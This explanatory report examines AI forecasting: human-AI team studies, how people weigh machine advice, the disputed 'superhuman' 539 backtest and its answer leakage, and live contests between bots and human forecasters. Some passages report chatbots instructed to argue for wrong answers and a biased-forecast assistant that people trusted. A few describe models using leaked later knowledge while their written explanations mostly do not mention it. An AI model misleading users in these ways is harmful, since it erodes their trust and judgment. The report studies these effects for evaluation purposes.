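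On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a gain called augmentation. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the two partners working alone by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so the experiments did not find complementarity on average.

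The combination did worse than the better partner by 0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, but did better by 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image. The gain in creation tasks is not statistically significant, since it is based on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task is. Forecasting a yes-or-no question resembles a decision task more than a creation task, although a forecaster can move part of the way towards the AI's probability and doesn't have to accept or reject its answer.

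An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows why the partners' relative skill matters. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the people who most need an AI forecaster's help may be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

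Vaccaro and colleagues' October 2026 update covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Human-AI combinations fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when the team left out eight outlying experiments. People improved more on their own unaided performance when the AI was the stronger partner, which makes the gain in the original assistant experiment less surprising.

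The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. People gained more in studies where the AI explained its output, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. People recruited through online work platforms gained less than other participants. Schoenegger and colleagues recruited through such a platform, so their figure might understate the benefit to professionals. However, the update treats these comparisons as exploratory, because the studies differed in many ways at once and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

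The estimated average gain for people may also be too high. Smaller experiments in the update reported larger gains, a pattern that can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A second statistical check found no sign of missing studies, but the analysis included only peer-reviewed papers.

None of this shows how much an assistant helps an expert forecaster. The original experiment did not settle whether skilled forecasters benefit less than others. Lippert and colleagues write that it remains to be studied whether AI can improve the predictions of researchers who know the field.

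### How people weigh machine advice

Whether a person gains from an assistant depends on how far they move towards its advice, and whether they move further when the advice is good. Researchers often measure this as the weight of advice:

Weight = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

If someone starts at 40%, sees an AI forecast of 70% and settles on 50%, the weight on the AI's advice is 10/30, or one third. It would be zero if they had ignored the forecast and one if they had copied it. Studies of advice from humans have long found that people move only part of the way toward it and give too much weight to their own first judgment.

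Research has found that people trust machines both too little and too much. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make errors. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people prefer an algorithm's advice under some conditions, which is called algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible, since someone may trust a machine at first and then lose confidence after a visible mistake. This reaction is risky for a forecaster, because even a perfectly calibrated bot will appear wrong on one in five of its 80% forecasts.

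In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 people to forecast quantities for a fictional city manager, then let them revise their forecasts after seeing advice. When people saw forecasts from two AI sources, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight and divided the rest between the two. In rounds where getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some people did not try to get it and others tried but failed. An AI assistant may therefore help less on average in an office than in an experiment that shows everyone the advice.

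Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured in more detail how people revise probabilities. They showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then classified each person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, participants moved their probabilities towards the AI's classification by an average of seven percentage points.

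People who already agreed with the AI hardly changed their estimates. On average, those who had said more than about 62% didn't move when the AI's verdict was "over 21", and those who had said less than about 31% didn't move when it was "under 21". Yet agreement from a second informative source should usually make people more confident. People moved most when the AI's verdict contradicted a strong belief, but standard probability theory predicts a different pattern. If a verdict is reliable enough to triple the odds, it should move someone from 50% to 75%, but from 5% only to 14%. The pattern was similar whether or not Kovach and colleagues told people how accurate the AI was. Their AI gave only a verdict, so people may respond differently to a bot that gives a probability, such as 70%.

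Conversation seems to increase an AI's influence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people two-choice questions about physics, probability and logic, then had a chatbot argue for one of the answers. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the unreliable chatbot 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, and the two were about equally persuasive.

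In another of the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Conversations were also much more persuasive than a plain statement of the AI's answer. The questions were hard (students in an earlier test got only 47% right), so participants had little knowledge to help them resist a bad argument. Even so, the results fit the finding that people accepted help from an assistant designed to give biased forecasts.

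The Auckland students had the opposite problem, because they moved their forecasts too little towards those of a model that was much better than they were. They had to ask their chatbot for predictions and decide what to do with them, whereas Jones and colleagues instructed their chatbot to persuade. This difference suggests that the form of the advice can matter as much as people's general attitude to AI.

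A stated probability may not be enough to show people when to trust an AI. In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, though the quality of its explanation substantially changed the effect of confidence. Making the probabilities more accurate may not be enough either. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's probability of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and ran a similar test with loan applications. Calibration reduced the average gap between the rain model's probabilities and the actual frequencies from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, but it did not raise people's stated trust and was not enough on its own to bring their decisions closer to the model's predictions.

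Nizri and colleagues offer an explanation from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. With the values the researchers used, a stated 90% has the effect of about 79%, and a stated 10% that of about 17%. When the researchers exaggerated the calibrated probabilities to compensate, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely, though that doesn't necessarily mean the decisions were better. This is a poor solution for a forecasting service, because the displayed numbers would mislead anyone who took them literally.

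People can learn to interpret an AI's confidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly guessed from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was correct. They learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one whose confidence was higher when it was less accurate.

Forecasting rarely provides such quick feedback. Suppose a bot says 90% on ten independent questions, but such events happen only 70% of the time. There is still about a 15% chance that at least nine of them will happen, which would make the bot look well calibrated or even too cautious. If the questions are about wars or elections, a user may have to wait months or years to see those ten outcomes.

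## Did early claims of superhuman AI forecasting hold up?

On September 8, 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, announced an AI forecaster called FiveThirtyNine, or 539, and described it as superhuman. It based the claim on a backtest, which used questions whose answers were already known. Critics soon pointed out ways the bot could have had access to information about the outcomes, a problem called leakage. In a later re-test on other questions, the bot did much worse than the human crowd. The claim did not hold up, though the evidence against it also has weaknesses.

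### The 539 result

*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes 539 as a simple scaffold around OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model wrote search queries, summarized the articles it found, and weighed reasons for and against the event. It then corrected for the negativity and sensationalism of news, gave a tentative probability, and checked it before giving a final one.

The test used 177 past questions from Metaculus. The developers assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023, and they gave it access only to articles published before a set date, so that it would have the same information as the people who forecast at the time.

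Phan and colleagues reported an accuracy of 87.7% for the bot, plus or minus 1.4 points, and 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd, but their announcement did not define accuracy. Accuracy usually means the share of questions on which a forecaster was on the right side of 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same. One reader guessed that they meant the average probability given to the actual outcome, a measure that rewards exaggerated confidence.

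The Brier scores are more informative. The crowd scored 0.0952 and the bot scored slightly better, at 0.0934. Before recalibration, though, the bot scored 0.0999, so its lead came entirely from a correction that nobody applied to the crowd. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a critique by the competing developer FutureSearch, suggests asking whether the bot would still win if the crowd's forecasts were recalibrated too.

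On 177 questions, neither difference means much. If the bot's and the crowd's forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be about 0.005. That is larger than the recalibrated bot's lead of 0.0018 and about the same as the uncorrected bot's deficit of 0.0047. At face value, then, the bot and the crowd performed about equally well. Phan and colleagues called this superhuman because a crowd's combined forecast beats most individuals. That use of the word is debatable, but whether the equality was real matters more.

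### The re-test and the dispute

Danny Halawi, who had led work on an earlier AI forecaster, ran 539's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141, according to his results as quoted in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion of 539 on the forum LessWrong.

The bot's 0.195 should be compared with the crowd's score on the same questions rather than with the bot's earlier 0.0934, because the crowd also scored worse than before, which suggests that the new questions were harder. The bot trailed the crowd by 0.054, about as much as it beat someone who answers 50% to everything. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large on 324 questions.

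Halawi argued that the developers were wrong about the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data should end. GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the House at the end of October 2023, which was the subject of a Metaculus question. This is limited evidence of a wrong cutoff, because a model trained on data through the end of October could have that information without contradicting the stated cutoff.

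*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more worrying example. GPT-4o normally replied that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, but when the researchers told it that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of November 15. This does not prove that the model had seen reports of the meeting, because newspapers had already discussed a November visit the month before and the model could have guessed the day.

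The other dispute was about whether search results leaked later news. One of the developers' example questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024. When a LessWrong commenter searched Google for the topic and limited results to pages from before October 2023, the first result was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from April 19, 2024. Phan and colleagues had scored the question as No, so an article about later hostilities could have made the forecast worse. The example shows that later news can get past a date filter, but it doesn't show that leakage improved 539's score.

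The developers replied that they had screened out leaks more carefully than their critics assumed, and defended the word "superhuman". The commenter later confirmed that the code checked for tags showing when a publisher last updated an article, but suspected that the tags were unreliable. According to Paleka and colleagues, the system also had a filter to discard articles that obviously contained information from after the forecast date.

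There are doubts about the re-test as well. Halawi posted it as a thread on X, with less detail than a paper, and one LessWrong commenter thought the bot's results were so poor that someone else should check the method. The re-test was also a backtest that used 539's own search tools, so the searches could have leaked answers. Leaks would normally have helped the bot, though, so they can't easily explain why it did badly. But because the re-test used different questions, it can't show how much of the original score came from leakage.

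Users also found forecasts that were wrong on logical grounds alone. The bot gave Iran a 35% chance of possessing a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30% before 2040, although anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. It gave a 15% chance that two Californian teams would meet in the 2025 NBA finals, which is impossible because California's teams all play in the same half of the league. Users picked these examples because they were bad, so the examples don't measure the bot's average accuracy. Phan and colleagues had warned that the bot's probabilities were not always consistent and that it did poorly on very recent events.

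### How a backtest leaks answers

The simplest kind of leakage happens when a model has learned the outcome in training. Companies publish cutoff dates to warn users about outdated answers, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues note that a published date may cover only the main training data, not user feedback collected afterwards. A chatbot's standing instructions can also contain later facts. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude, which had a cutoff of November 2024, reportedly included Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

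Search results can also reveal the answer when a bot is tested on past events, even if the search is limited to pages dated before the outcome. Publishers update articles without changing the date, and old pages carry new comments, adverts and sidebars. For example, Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages from January to September 2024. They got a page dated January 14 that mentioned the prize, which wasn't announced until October.

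A bot that missed the page leaking the answer might give a 3% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.94. A bot that read the page might say 97%, for a score of 0.0009. In a test of 177 questions, that one leak would improve the average score by 0.0053, almost three times 539's lead over the crowd. Four smaller leaks that each moved a correct forecast from 70% to 90% would be enough to produce that entire lead.

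Removing edited articles does not solve the problem, because a search engine's ranking of old pages can reflect what became important later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the results prominently featured pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A bot asked to forecast the next pandemic from those results would get a hint from the selection of articles.

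Filtering can also introduce bias. If an article originally pointed to the wrong outcome and the publisher later corrected it, the filter would discard the corrected version, and the bot would never receive the misleading evidence that forecasters had at the time.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only because she had already died. A bot that knew the test was taking place in 2025 could infer that the answer was No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset behind Halawi's earlier system had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting, and that at least 10% in another dataset were trivial for the same reason.

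Questions that a language model writes from old news articles have a further flaw, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that in advance, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this dataset and gave it no news. It answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%, but only 55% of Metaculus questions.

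A bot may also find the crowd's own forecast, in its training data or through search, and match the crowd simply by copying it.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that any of these flaws inflated the published scores, but they argue that outsiders can't rule it out.

### Telling a model to forget

Companies train each new model on more recent data, so fewer past questions fall after its cutoff. Some researchers have therefore used older questions and told the model to ignore what it knows about the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether this works.

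Researchers gave nine models about 200 Metaculus questions that had resolved before all of the models' knowledge cutoffs and about 275 that had resolved after them. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. The remaining gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length, both dozens of times larger than 539's lead over the crowd.

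The best evidence that the later questions were not simply harder comes from those that resolved in the last three months of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 a worse 0.204, although the two had similar scores on questions that neither could have seen answered. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff rather than at a shared date.

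Li and colleagues also checked the Metaculus crowd, which scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. This check is less convincing because they used only forecasts from the first two weeks of each question, and because both scores are so close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, that a real difference in difficulty might not show.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data mentions elections and wars so often. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited ratifications that it should not have used. Most leaks were harder to spot from the models' written explanations. An audit found that about 98% of the explanations did not mention later events.

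This result shows how much a model can gain if its assumed cutoff is wrong. It doesn't apply directly to 539, because its developers relied on a real cutoff and did not ask the model to pretend it lacked knowledge. Li and colleagues tested only instructions to ignore knowledge, so removing that knowledge from the model might work better.

### The case for backtests

Backtests remain popular because live tests are slow. A live test of forecasts about next year takes a year, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. With a backtest, a developer can compare many versions of a bot on hundreds of past questions and get the scores immediately.

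Paleka and colleagues also suggest a much stricter cutoff, using only questions about events after the model's release date, since a company can't train a finished model on later events. They also recommend searching a saved collection of articles with reliable dates, and using only questions for which both a Yes and a No could have been confirmed by the time of the test. These rules leave fewer questions, most of them about the near future. A fixed set of questions also goes out of date as companies train new models on more recent data. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* therefore introduces ForecastBench, which continually adds new questions.

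Leakage may matter less when a developer is only comparing two versions of a bot, because both may benefit from it equally. But a version that runs more searches has more chances to find a leaked answer, so it could win the backtest without forecasting any better.

Some systems developed with backtests have later done well on live questions. The company Lightning Rod trained its Foresight-32B model on past questions, and the model later ranked first in live sports forecasting on the Prophet Arena benchmark. Mantic uses backtests to compare designs, and its bots have ranked highly in Metaculus' live tournaments. The AIA Forecaster came close to market prices in a small live test. However, bot makers who don't backtest have also stayed competitive, so these results don't show that backtesting caused the systems' success.

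More recent backtests have led to more cautious claims. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they "ostensibly" beat the crowd but scored significantly worse than expert forecasters. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times backtest of US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls for the models' cutoffs, in which an AI forecaster only matched the market. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight such decisions a year, so this test must have been small.

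### What a credible claim needs

A claim of superhuman forecasting is credible only if the bot was tested on questions that were still unresolved when it answered them. The bot can then search the internet freely, because the outcomes don't exist yet and can't leak. In the LessWrong discussion, a member of the Metaculus team invited the developers of 539 to enter Metaculus's live tournament for bots and offered to pay for their use of the model. The best bots in that quarter's tournament trailed the Pro forecasters.

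For a fair comparison, people and bots must also forecast at the same time. FutureSearch criticizes a 2024 paper by Hsieh and colleagues for comparing human forecasts made on April 15 with AI forecasts made on a later, unspecified date. The paper relied on Google's date filter to keep newer information out of the AI's searches.

A test needs far more questions to confirm a small lead than a large one. *Forecasting with LLMs* points out that the 2024 "silicon crowd" study tested forecasts made in real time, but the study had only 31 questions. Confirming a lead as small as 539's would take more than 4,000 independent questions if the bot and the crowd were again typically ten points apart.

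The questions should also cover several periods, because one event can decide many questions from the same period. Paleka and colleagues give the example of bots forecasting American politics in 2025 from September 2024. A sound forecast would allow for either candidate winning the presidential election, but a bot that assumed one winner would have about an even chance of beating that forecast on many questions at once. If researchers compare many bots over a single period, the top bot may have ranked first because of a lucky guess of this kind.

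Finally, if the developers recalibrate the bot's forecasts, they should recalibrate the crowd's in the same way, and fit both corrections on earlier questions outside the test.

In 2024, FutureSearch defined a superhuman forecaster as one that consistently beats the crowd on enough randomly selected questions from a good forecasting platform. It thought it unlikely that any AI forecaster was close to the crowd's accuracy at the time. FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, now claims that AI has reached the superhuman level, according to The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He has a commercial interest in that claim, as his company did in disputing 539's claim.

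## How do AI forecasters now compare with the best human forecasters?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence comes from three live comparisons. Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of Pro forecasters and a team of bots, ForecastBench ranks AI systems against superforecasters, and the Metaculus Cup lets people and bots compete on the same questions. None has shown that AI forecasters are reliably better than the top humans.

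### Pro forecasters against bots

In the Spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's list. The Pros had three days for each question and the bots had the last 90 minutes of that period, so both could use nearly the same news. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

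Metaculus ranked all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and put the top ten on the bot team, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky guesses on the 99 shared questions. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

The table below gives the bot team's head-to-head scores, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score was −20.03. Because the score is logarithmic, this means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did, such as 57% when the Pros said 70%. In Spring 2026, the bots would typically have said 69% when the Pros said 70%.

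| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Typical shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest result. If the two teams were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. The Summer interval in the table is estimated from that p-value. It is wider than the Spring interval, so the Summer score is less precise, even though it is closer to zero. Chance could also easily explain the change between the two seasons (p = 0.784).

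The improvement since mid-2025 is much harder to attribute to luck. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and Spring 2026, about four times the standard error of that difference. Before that, they showed no clear progress against the Pros over four seasons. The early scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones, because Metaculus used only yes-or-no questions in 2024 and added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025 (Wilson and Bash).

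In Spring 2026, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A forecaster can win more often without being more accurate. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90%, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 95%. The overconfident forecaster wins by 5 points nine times out of ten, but loses by 69 points when the event doesn't happen, and so does worse on average.

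The bots trailed the Pros by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numeric ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures, since the Pros answered only 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions. The rules for numeric questions may also have helped the bots slightly. Metaculus' system rejects extremely bad numeric forecasts, so a bot that submits one is not penalized. Some bot makers had also raised their scores by putting all the probability on whole numbers, which is hard to do by hand on the website. Metaculus changes the format of questions that allow this when it finds them.

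Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the team scores suggest. In Spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, and the best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth. By Summer, only four Pros did, and Pros held six of the top ten places. Metaculus treats these rankings as less reliable than the team comparison, because with more individuals, luck is more likely to put someone in the wrong place.

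In Spring, the top bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.51 points, while the ten-bot team trailed by 1.25. The bots may have done better as a team because they worked separately, which left more to gain from combining their forecasts. The Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments, so each Pro's forecast probably already included some of the others' knowledge.

In Spring, teams of two to ten bots performed similarly, and larger teams did worse. In Summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, slightly worse than the top-ten team of 2024. The near-tie with the Pros therefore applies to a small group of the best bots, and someone who picks a bot at random should expect much worse forecasts.

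Specialized systems now forecast better than ordinary chatbots. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which all use the same prompt with different language models. One came first among the bots in early 2025, but the best of them came 18th in Spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold, the software built around a model, improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself. Astral Codex Ten puts general models about six months behind the specialized systems.

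In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its community's crowd forecast by April and the Pros by mid-2027. The projection came from a leaderboard of models using a standard prompt, and according to Astral Codex Ten, those models were still only approaching the community's accuracy in May. The specialized bots, however, nearly matched the Pros more than a year before the date projected for overtaking them.

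### ForecastBench

ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. A program writes dataset questions from templates and public data, such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Entrants may use any tools or combination of models, and they also receive the market price. According to Dominus (2026), no forecaster had convincingly beaten that price by August.

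ForecastBench compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters who answered its questions in July 2024. In spring 2026, the superforecasters' scores were still the highest on both market and dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives their score on market questions as 80.3, compared with 75.8 for the best AI system. On this scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50.

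By July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had changed its assessment. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and that a system from the company Cassi AI then became the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. Cassi's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

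Dataset questions suit AI systems, since much of the work is looking up figures and calculating base rates. On a preliminary leaderboard that uses only these questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill, because they more often require judgment about a one-off event.

For the overall ranking, the institute tested whether each leading system was less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would make the system look at least this much worse 41% of the time. This is different from a 41% chance that they are equally accurate. The other p-values are also too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they support it less, because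 such results would be less common if the systems were equal to the superforecasters.

The leading AI system may also look better than it is, because the benchmark uses the same questions to pick the leader and to compare it with human forecasters. Dominus counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 11, including many versions of the same systems. With that many entries, the top one has probably had some good luck. Metaculus reduces this problem by using separate questions to choose its bot team.

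Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial interest in the result, objects mainly to the human baseline. The superforecasters have not taken part since 2024, while developers have kept improving and resubmitting their systems. No 2026 system competed with them on the same live questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate statistically how hard the two sets of questions were. For example, if the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.10 in 2024 and a new system scores 0.10 in 2026 on questions that were easier by 0.01, the system is behind by 0.01. The institute itself says that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

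Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. In its own service, superforecasters discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment cites research from the Good Judgment Project, an earlier series of forecasting experiments, in which teams consistently did better than individuals. If the same holds here, a team of superforecasters would have set a higher standard in ForecastBench.

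A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post made nearly the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. Both objections have merit, since the ForecastBench baseline is probably harder to beat than one superforecaster working alone and easier to beat than a team that talks and updates its forecasts. The reader's objection applies less to Cassi's system, which itself combines several models.

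Good Judgment reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but acknowledges that the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus's statement that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". That statement was out of date within weeks, when Metaculus published its Spring result on September 2 in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

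Asking superforecasters and AI systems the same new questions at the same time would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024, even if the forecasters didn't work in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results appear to have come out by the beginning of December. Good Judgment has already said that another single round would just become outdated again, and would prefer a continuing contest in which everyone can update their forecasts.

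### The 2026 Metaculus Cup

On September 5, an AI forecaster won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots, and the Summer 2026 edition had hundreds of entrants. AI forecasters also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. In the Spring Cup, people had come first and second, and Preseen's bot had come third.

The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship. According to the Hindustan Times, the entrants whose forecasts were "closest for longest" earned the most points. This matches Metaculus' peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else on a question and averages the difference over the whole time the question is open. Metaculus then adds up the scores across questions.

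Adding up scores rewards forecasters for answering more questions. Someone who averages 10 points on 50 questions finishes with 500 and beats someone who averages 15 on 30 questions, who finishes with 450. This rule makes sense because a high average on a few questions may be luck, but it favors bots, which can easily answer every question.

One of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the Spring Cup, in the top 3%, but nearly everyone it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. Among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, which is in the bottom half.

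Averaging scores over time also rewards frequent updating, so a bot can outscore people without judging the evidence any better than they do. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, everyone starts at 70%, and news halfway through makes 95% the right forecast. The bot moves to 95% at once, while the people take 20 days. If the event happens, the bot leads by about 31 points on each of those 20 days, which adds 6 points to its average for the question.

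The Cup reasonably rewards fast updating, which is valuable to anyone who wants a current forecast. But a Cup win can't show whether the bot would have beaten a skilled person who looked at the same question on the same day. The contests between Pros and bots are a better test of this, because they score each forecast only when the question closes, and Metaculus does not require the bots to update.

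One Cup is also a small sample. It had about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, and a single event, such as a war that raises oil prices, can affect several of them. If the ten strongest entrants were five people and five bots, all equally skilled, bots would take both of the top two places 22% of the time and at least three of the top five half the time. The actual result would therefore be unsurprising even if bots had no advantage.

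The order also changed late in the contest. On August 20, about two weeks before the end, a leaderboard in Telling the Future showed bots in first, fourth and fifth place. Mantic's bot was fifth then, but FutureSearch's bot finished fifth.

The winner was Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas who estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. It beat the systems of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. This may mean that good forecasting tools are now cheap, or that the leading bots are so close in skill that their ranking is a matter of luck. Liang's bot was also leading a separate AI-only contest at the time, which suggests that its win was not all luck.

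The people in the Cup may not have been the world's best forecasters. Anyone could enter, and human entrants shared only $5,000 in prize money, whereas Metaculus selects and pays its Pros. Some of the people may also have used AI. The Cup is good evidence that bots can compete with keen human forecasters over four months, but weaker evidence about how they compare with the best.

### What "no significant difference" means

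Two forecasters may differ greatly in accuracy even when a test finds no significant difference between them. In Metaculus' series, for example, the bots trailed the Pros by 8.9 points in the last quarter of 2024, and the confidence interval just included zero. Concluding that the bots had caught up would have been a mistake, because the Pros won clearly in both of the next two seasons.

To show that two forecasters are practically equal, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. If the limit were 5 points in either direction, the Spring 2026 interval of −4.87 to 2.37 would fall just inside it. The Summer interval would extend beyond it, even though the Summer score was almost zero.

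The two 2026 seasons combined give an average gap of about −1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4.1 to 2.1. Spring has more weight in this average because its estimate was more precise. For scale, a forecaster who answered 36% or 64% at random on a series of coin flips would trail one who always said 50% by about 4 points. The interval therefore allows for a moderate lead for the Pros or a small lead for the bots. The results are not consistent with an average gap as large as any from 2024 or 2025. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent and that both seasons measure the same gap, although the bots changed between them.

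The other comparisons make rough parity more believable because they have different weaknesses. An out-of-date human baseline could explain the ForecastBench result, and constant updating could explain the Cup result, but neither could explain the near-tie with Metaculus' current Pros in contests that score a single moment. However, the three comparisons are not fully independent. Cassi's bot, for example, did well in all of them, and every result so far mainly reflects short-term forecasts. Even ForecastBench adds a system to its main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so the system's first ranking can depend only on what happened in those 50 days.

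The evidence suggests that the best AI systems are now roughly equal to top human forecasters on questions like those in ForecastBench and the Cup, but it doesn't yet show that they are better. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on such questions. Less than two weeks later, Metaculus published its Summer results, in which the Pros were still ahead by a quarter of a point.

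Finding out whether bots or the best human forecasters are ahead could take years. If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in Spring 2026, it would take about 1,300 questions for a true lead of one point to reach twice its standard error. With about 100 shared questions a season, that would take about 13 seasons, and developers would have replaced the bots many times by then.

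## When can combining two forecasts beat the better one?

The best bots and the best people now seem to be about equally accurate, so averaging their probabilities might produce a more accurate forecast than either. Whether it does depends on how much they differ in accuracy and how much they disagree. For Brier scores, simple algebra gives the exact relationship.

### The averaging identity

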